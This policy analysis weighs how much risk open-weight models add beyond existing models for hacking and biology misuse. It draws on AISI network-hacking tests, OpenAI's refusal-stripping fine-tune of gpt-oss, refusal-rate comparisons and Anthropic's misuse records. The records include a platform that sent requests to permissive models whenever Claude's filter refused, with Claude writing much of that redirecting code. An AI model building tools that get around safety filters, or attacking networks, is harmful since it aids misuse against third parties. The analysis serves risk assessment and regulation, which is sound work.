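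In its December 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, UK AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had "broadly held". K3.1 Pro matched the results of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model. It became available in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released about five months after Mythos 5. The new test networks had better security than the one K3 had attacked, and neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

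By then, closed models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier one. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier network for the attacker to find. For Zero Energy, it had experts review the security design and left no deliberate way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

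GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to hack a network. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not just ask Astra to do the same. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 had scored 32% a few months before.

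Testers can measure how far open models lag behind closed ones only for abilities that open models have already reached. The estimated lag of four to seven months therefore may not predict when an open model will match Astra, though adding it to Astra's release date gives some time in the first half of 2027. AISI's July estimate compared GLM-5.2 with closed models from February and earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

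K3.1 Pro's results suggest that at least one open developer has since closed much of that gap. The next jump may be harder to copy if it requires more computing power than Chinese developers can get, or easier if they can train on the new model's answers. Developers can also choose to limit the capabilities they release, as Moonshot did when it left hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's training.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When closed models improve slowly, a model from six months ago is nearly as good as the latest one. But the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, so an open model only slightly behind Astra in time might still fail to break into the network at all.

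## Marginal uplift when other open models exist

How much a model helps someone depends on what they would otherwise have used. Anyone who could download GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 could also download DeepSeek V4 Pro or gpt-oss. Marginal uplift is what a model adds beyond everything already available. If S is the set of tools people can already get, including other models, and m is the new model, then:

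marginal uplift of m = expected harm with S and m − expected harm with S alone

Expected harm is each person's chance of trying, multiplied by their chance of success and the damage they would do, summed over everyone. A new model can therefore add harm by making success more likely or by leading more people to try.

In the detective-novel example, 45 of 100 readers learned the murderer's name with the publisher's model, and 30 of 100 did with only a web search. Suppose a rival's model had already raised the number to 43. The publisher's model would have an uplift of 15 points over a web search, but a marginal uplift of two points over the rival's model.

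The idea of marginal uplift comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which asks how much risk open models add to what closed models and older technology already pose. Bommasani and Kapoor had recommended the same approach in a policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. In their six-step method, an analyst describes the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how hard that risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

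Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own preliminary analyses, open models added little risk when used to search software for flaws, but a lot when used to make fake sexual images of real people. The conclusion about software assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks weaker now that Kimi K3 has taken over a simulated company network on its own.

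### Three baselines

A model usually looks most dangerous when it is compared with search engines and published literature. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. By 2025, models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems. This baseline is useful for judging whether AI as a whole makes harm more likely, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a single release, because a dozen similar models would each get credit for the same uplift.

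Comparing a model with other open models removes the double counting. Those models are the natural baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, and for anyone estimating how much harm a weakly guarded Chinese model adds.

Jailbroken closed models are often more capable than open ones, but they are less dependable, so an open model can still provide marginal uplift. Operators of closed models can ban users, a good jailbreak for the best models can be expensive to find, and governments can intervene. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a possible jailbreak of their cyber safeguards, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. No such order could have disabled a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe without checking how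 well its safeguards work.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The best open model already available can complete 60% of the steps in a harmful task. A self-hoster can run that model and strip out its refusals, so they get the full 60%. A customer can only use hosted services, where the model refuses to help, and completes 20% of the steps with search engines and older models. The table shows how many percentage points a new model would add for each of them.

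| New model | Added for the self-hoster | Added for the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Completes 55%, never refuses | 0 | 35 |
| Completes 70%, always refuses | 10 | 0 |
| Completes 70%, never refuses | 10 | 50 |

For the self-hoster, only ability above 60% matters. The 70% model adds 10 percentage points no matter how well it refuses, and the 55% model adds nothing. The customer benefits only from models that will answer. The 55% model helps the customer a great deal, even though it would look harmless in a comparison of abilities alone.

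The table assumes that the better model can do everything the worse one can. If the 55% model can complete some steps that the 60% model can't, the self-hoster gains by using both. If their failures were independent, the two together would complete 1 − (0.40 × 0.45), or 82% of the steps. Real models tend to fail on the same hard steps, so the gain would probably be much smaller.

Completing more steps doesn't always improve the chance of success. If the task needs every step, a beginner fails whether the model completes 60% or 70% of them, but an expert who can do the remaining 30% unaided might succeed only with the new model. If a host starts selling access to a modified copy of the 60% model without refusals, the customer gets the same help as the self-hoster, and the 55% model adds nothing for either of them.

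### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal uplift before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, because refusal tests on the released version are weak evidence of what an attacker could turn it into. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

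They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges with a command line and standard hacking tools.

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology results with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent the most someone could get by jailbreaking a closed model.

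The harmful version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on four sets of biology questions from SecureBio, and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. At least one other open model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. The main exception was a new test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss beat all three Chinese models even before the harmful training. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

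The harmful training made little difference to hacking performance. Every model failed on the simulated networks unless it received hints. But OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, so the study does not show how much gpt-oss added to what Chinese open models already offered. gpt-oss may have added something, since it outscored R1-0528 on the Cybench hacking exercises.

OpenAI had an interest in finding a small effect. However, Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead in biology. Training the models equally might have reduced the lead of three to five points, perhaps to nothing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also came out too late for the SecureBio tests, and including them could only have narrowed gpt-oss's lead over the best other open model or left it unchanged.

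#### How later models have dated the result

The study's findings apply to the open models of August 2025. If OpenAI released gpt-oss today, it would add almost nothing for a hacker who can run Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro and remove their refusals, because both are much better at hacking. The findings are also no reason for reassurance about K3.1 Pro, which would need its own comparison with the best open models available when its weights came out.

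OpenAI also relied on gpt-oss's absolute ability. In biology, o3 was below what OpenAI calls "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But OpenAI had already begun to treat ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High in biology. Chinese open models of late 2026 also appear to know at least as much practical biology as the models that gave novices a large advantage in 2025, so a small margin over the best open model is less reassuring than it was.

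Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could raise the frontier to a dangerous level even if no single release made a clear jump. If ten releases each added four points to the best available score, every developer could truthfully report a small margin over existing models, but the score would have risen by 40 points.

### "Other models exist, so weak safeguards add little"

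The developer of a weakly guarded model can point to the alternatives in its defence. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Another open model can already do the harmful task about as well.
2. The same people can get that model and afford to run it.
3. Its safeguards are just as weak, or those people can remove them.
4. It will remain available whatever this developer does.

If all four are true, weak safeguards on the new model add little harm.

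The premise about ability fails for a model that is more capable than all other open models. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, no other open model had matched its results on UK AISI's simulated networks. The premise is much easier to defend for Reflection AI's Beam. Amazon (2026) tested open models to compare them with its own new model, Ergo. Beam scored 4.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, while K3.1 Pro scored 63.3%.

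An open model can be too large or expensive for some users to run. Someone with only a home computer, for example, cannot use Kimi K3 in place of a small model. A new small model may therefore increase what that user can do, even when much better models are free to download.

For the self-hoster in the worked example, weak safeguards add little even if the model has no competitors. The customer benefits from them unless a comparable model is already available with safeguards just as weak. Many open models refuse far more than others. Mistral measured how often several of them refused malicious cyber requests, averaging the results from three public benchmarks:

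| Model | Malicious cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

Mistral was testing its own product against competitors, and its figures are plain refusal rates, which reveal little about jailbreaks. Still, if the figures are roughly right, DeepSeek can't excuse V4 Pro's rate by pointing to Kimi K3, because most people who ask K3 for the same help get a refusal. The next developer to release a model as capable and permissive as V4 Pro would have a better excuse, since V4 Pro is already cheap and widely available.

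The premise that other open models will remain available is strong for models already released, because nobody can recall the copies. For that reason, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article by the Washington think tank CNAS first published in Just Security, argues that a hasty ban on Chinese models would fail. But a developer that cites a competitor's future model is relying on a forecast, and the competitor may delay the release, add better safeguards or keep the weights private.

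The argument therefore holds for a model that is behind the open frontier and is no easier to get or more permissive than its competitors. Many releases fit that description, but those that advance the frontier do not.

### One release, one developer or all Chinese developers

Marginal uplift also depends on which models count as alternatives. If Chinese companies make the best open models, the closest alternative to one Chinese model is often another. Each release may then add little uplift, even though Chinese releases together add a great deal.

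The Artificial Analysis Cyber Index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and patches software flaws. In the comparison Mistral published with its weights in October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led with 57%, followed by MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, with 56% and Mistral Large 4 with 51%. Removing DeepSeek's model would lower the best score by one point, removing Xiaomi's alone would not change it, and removing all the Chinese models would lower it by six points.

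Removing the Chinese models from the comparison would lower the top score by six points. Without Mistral Large 4, the drop would be 23 points, because the next-best non-Chinese model, Beam, scored 34%. Mistral chose which models to show, so a fuller list might give a different result.

Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026 with a larger set of scores. The next table uses these scores to show how far the best open score would fall without Kimi K3.1 Pro, without GLM-5.3, and without both. The first three numeric columns exclude Ergo to show the position just before its release, and the last column includes it.

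| Benchmark | Without K3.1 Pro | Without GLM-5.3 | Without both | Without both, once Ergo exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 26.4 | 0 | 33.2 | 17.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 30.0 | 0 | 32.6 | 14.4 |
| DeepSWE | 8.4 | 0 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 0 |

The problem is clearest on FrontierSWE v2. Before Ergo, K3.1 Pro added nothing to the best score and GLM-5.3 added less than one point, but the two together added more than four points. Assessing the two releases separately and adding the results would have missed most of their joint effect.

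On the other three tests, K3.1 Pro was far enough ahead to account for most of the joint effect by itself. Moonshot therefore can't point to other Chinese models to show that K3.1 Pro added little.

Ergo reduced the Chinese contribution on all four tests and eliminated it on FrontierSWE v2. But K3.1 Pro still had the best open score in eight of the 12 rows Amazon published. Ergo led in the other four, three of which were Amazon's internal tests. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis, Ergo scored 38 and K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026).

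These tests measure programming and scientific work, which overlap with hacking, but they do not measure misuse. KIberblick notes that Amazon did not compare Ergo with any DeepSeek model. Such a comparison might have made the other Chinese releases look less important individually but more important as a group.

Developers can also get different rankings when they test the same models. Mistral reported 41% for its own model and 40% for GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whereas Amazon measured 30.1% and 36.9%. Mistral's one-point lead therefore can't establish that a European model has replaced a Chinese one at the frontier.

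Chinese models are also widely used. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, reports that their share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) cites an investor's estimate that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. These figures mostly reflect legitimate use, but they suggest that many people would have to switch models if the Chinese ones disappeared, and some would find the alternatives less capable or more expensive.

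Whether to assess one model or a group of models depends on the decision. Z.ai controls only its own releases, so it should measure how much uplift GLM-5.3 adds when K3.1 Pro is already available. A government considering rules for every Chinese developer should compare the best open models available with and without those developers' releases. It would be a mistake to use GLM-5.3's small effect to argue that such rules would achieve little, or to blame Z.ai for the whole group's effect.

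Even the group comparison is a simplification, because it assumes that other developers would have released the same models anyway. American politicians have called for open models specifically to compete with Chinese ones. Without the Chinese releases, Western companies might have felt less pressure to publish weights, in which case the effect of those releases is larger than the scores suggest. Western companies might also have released more open models themselves, which would make the effect smaller.

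### The same excuse for everyone, and the cost of earlier access

Suppose two developers release equally capable models without safeguards on the same day. Each can truthfully say that its model added nothing, because the other was available. But if both had withheld their models, nobody would have had the new ability. If every developer may use this excuse, no one is responsible for harm they could have prevented together.

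There is a good reply when the releases come at different times. If a competitor would have published an equally dangerous model later, the first developer is responsible for giving people the ability earlier. Roughly:

harm from earlier access = extra harm per month × months until the competitor's release

For example, suppose a new ability leads to two successful attacks a month, and a competitor would have released it four months later. The first release then causes about eight extra attacks. The competitor's plans limit but don't remove the first developer's responsibility. The early months may also be the worst, because defenders have had less time to fix software or otherwise prepare.

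*Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) suggests that these periods are short. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 about four months after OpenAI first showed it. He expects that once one developer has demonstrated a dangerous ability, others will match it within months.

The head start can vary widely between abilities. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026, and Ergo followed on 1 December. In Amazon's results for ProgramBench, another programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 24.1 and Ergo 23.5, so K3.1 Pro's release brought that level of ability forward by about a month at most. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ergo was still 17 points behind, so K3.1 Pro's head start had not ended.

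The reply has a weakness, because competitors' release dates affect each other. A developer that hurries because it expects a competitor to release soon gives that competitor a reason to hurry too. Each may bring the other's release forward by a few months, and the months add up over several generations of models. This is why Adler thinks good safety practices are not enough unless every relevant developer adopts them, which he calls "the adoption problem".

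### What offenders have actually used

Records of misuse show what some offenders chose when several models were available. Most of the detailed evidence comes from developers of closed models, especially Anthropic. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of these accounts (67.3%) had used AI to write malware.

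Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group with apparent links to Russian espionage used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The offenders used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of distillation, no case involved the stronger Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so we can't infer from them how common each kind of misuse is.

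Many of these people went to considerable trouble to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. Some disguised their location, bought access through resellers or used stolen keys. They probably found Claude more useful or convenient than the open alternatives, even with its safeguards and the risk of a ban. But this is weak evidence about offenders in general, because Anthropic's records include only people who used Claude.

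#### The biology cases

The same report describes five biology cases, and in most of them scientists got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In the case most relevant to marginal uplift, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The platform's developer then set it up to use a competitor's model whenever Claude refused a request. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days and began sending biology requests to more permissive models. The platform's software included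 a test to check that requests Claude would normally reject were not sent to Claude.

In this case, Claude's safeguards diverted requests to another model instead of stopping them. Anthropic does not name the competitor or say whether the permissive models were Chinese or open-weight, so the case shows only that permissive alternatives can make a strict model's safeguards less effective. Anthropic also benefits commercially when readers blame its competitors, though the account reflects poorly on Anthropic too, because Claude had written much of the code that redirected the requests.

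In another case, the safeguards appear to have worked better. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the dangerous topics, so all the exchanges were with two weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these had provided mainly clerical help, but it could not see whether the researcher had also asked an open model the blocked questions.

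In the other three cases, Claude's filters mostly did not intervene. One user got Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two others worked on venoms and toxins. A permissive open model would have added little for these users because Claude was already helping them. Anthropic says it designed the filter to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and it now thinks only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities.

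#### What the records miss

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware leaves no record with its developer. In one of the weapons cases Anthropic reported, a military researcher in China used Claude to build software for targeting air defences while also running a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic would have had nothing to report if the researcher had used only the self-hosted model.

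The scarcity of recorded misuse of self-hosted Chinese models is therefore almost no evidence that such misuse is rare. Police may find these models on seized computers, and victims may find traces of them in an attack, but identifying the exact model is difficult. In 2024, dark-web sellers advertised AI tools for finding software flaws, but Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether the tools used open models.

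Misuse is easier to detect when the victim can see what the model produced. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real incidents of fake sexual images involving open image models. An attacker who used a local language model to understand a piece of software would leave much less evidence.

### Permissive models and common rules

The platform that redirected its biology requests supports SecureBio's view that permissive open models undercut closed safeguards. So does the worked example, in which a model behind the frontier can still help people who have only had access to stricter models.

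But this view holds only when an open model is good enough for the task. The best closed models can still do things that no open model has matched, such as breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network every time. Safeguards on closed models protect against misuse of those abilities until an open model catches up. Offenders also keep trying to get access to Claude, which suggests they don't consider the free alternatives as good.

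SecureBio's view doesn't single out China either. Several Western models have also refused few of its dangerous prompts. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that the same rules should apply to every developer. It proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, before and after release, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A Chinese model that passed could enter the American market on the same terms as an American one. China would have little basis to object to the principle, since it already requires foreign and domestic developers of public AI services to pass a government content review.

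The recent evidence favours common rules over a ban on Chinese models alone. A ban would leave permissive Western models available, and Mistral Large 4 and Ergo have already reduced how much it could limit users' capabilities. Chatham House adds that where a model was built is little guide to how governments should regulate it, and that a British ban would hurt firms that can't afford the leading American models.

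The strongest argument for treating Chinese models differently is that Western governments have less influence over their developers. CNAS also criticizes Chinese models, including Kimi K3, for lacking guardrails. That is too strong for K3, which refused 94% of malicious cyber requests in Mistral's tests, but it fits V4 Pro's results better. Applying the same test to all models could distinguish K3 from V4 Pro, which a rule based on nationality would not do.

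A rule about access to the American market could make cloud companies and hosts stop offering a model that failed testing, which would protect against the customer in the worked example. The self-hoster could still use an old copy or get the weights from abroad. Testing would have to take place before publication to affect that person, wherever the developer was based. This is partly why a neutral international testing agency would be more useful than an American one, if China agreed to take part. Just Security suggests that such an agency might be best in the end.

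A common rule can also treat releases differently. Marginal uplift gives regulators a reason to test most thoroughly the models that would raise the open frontier, and to remove refusals before measuring what those models can do. In late 2026, such a rule would have meant the most testing for Moonshot's models, and it would mean the same for Amazon's or Mistral's if either company took the lead.
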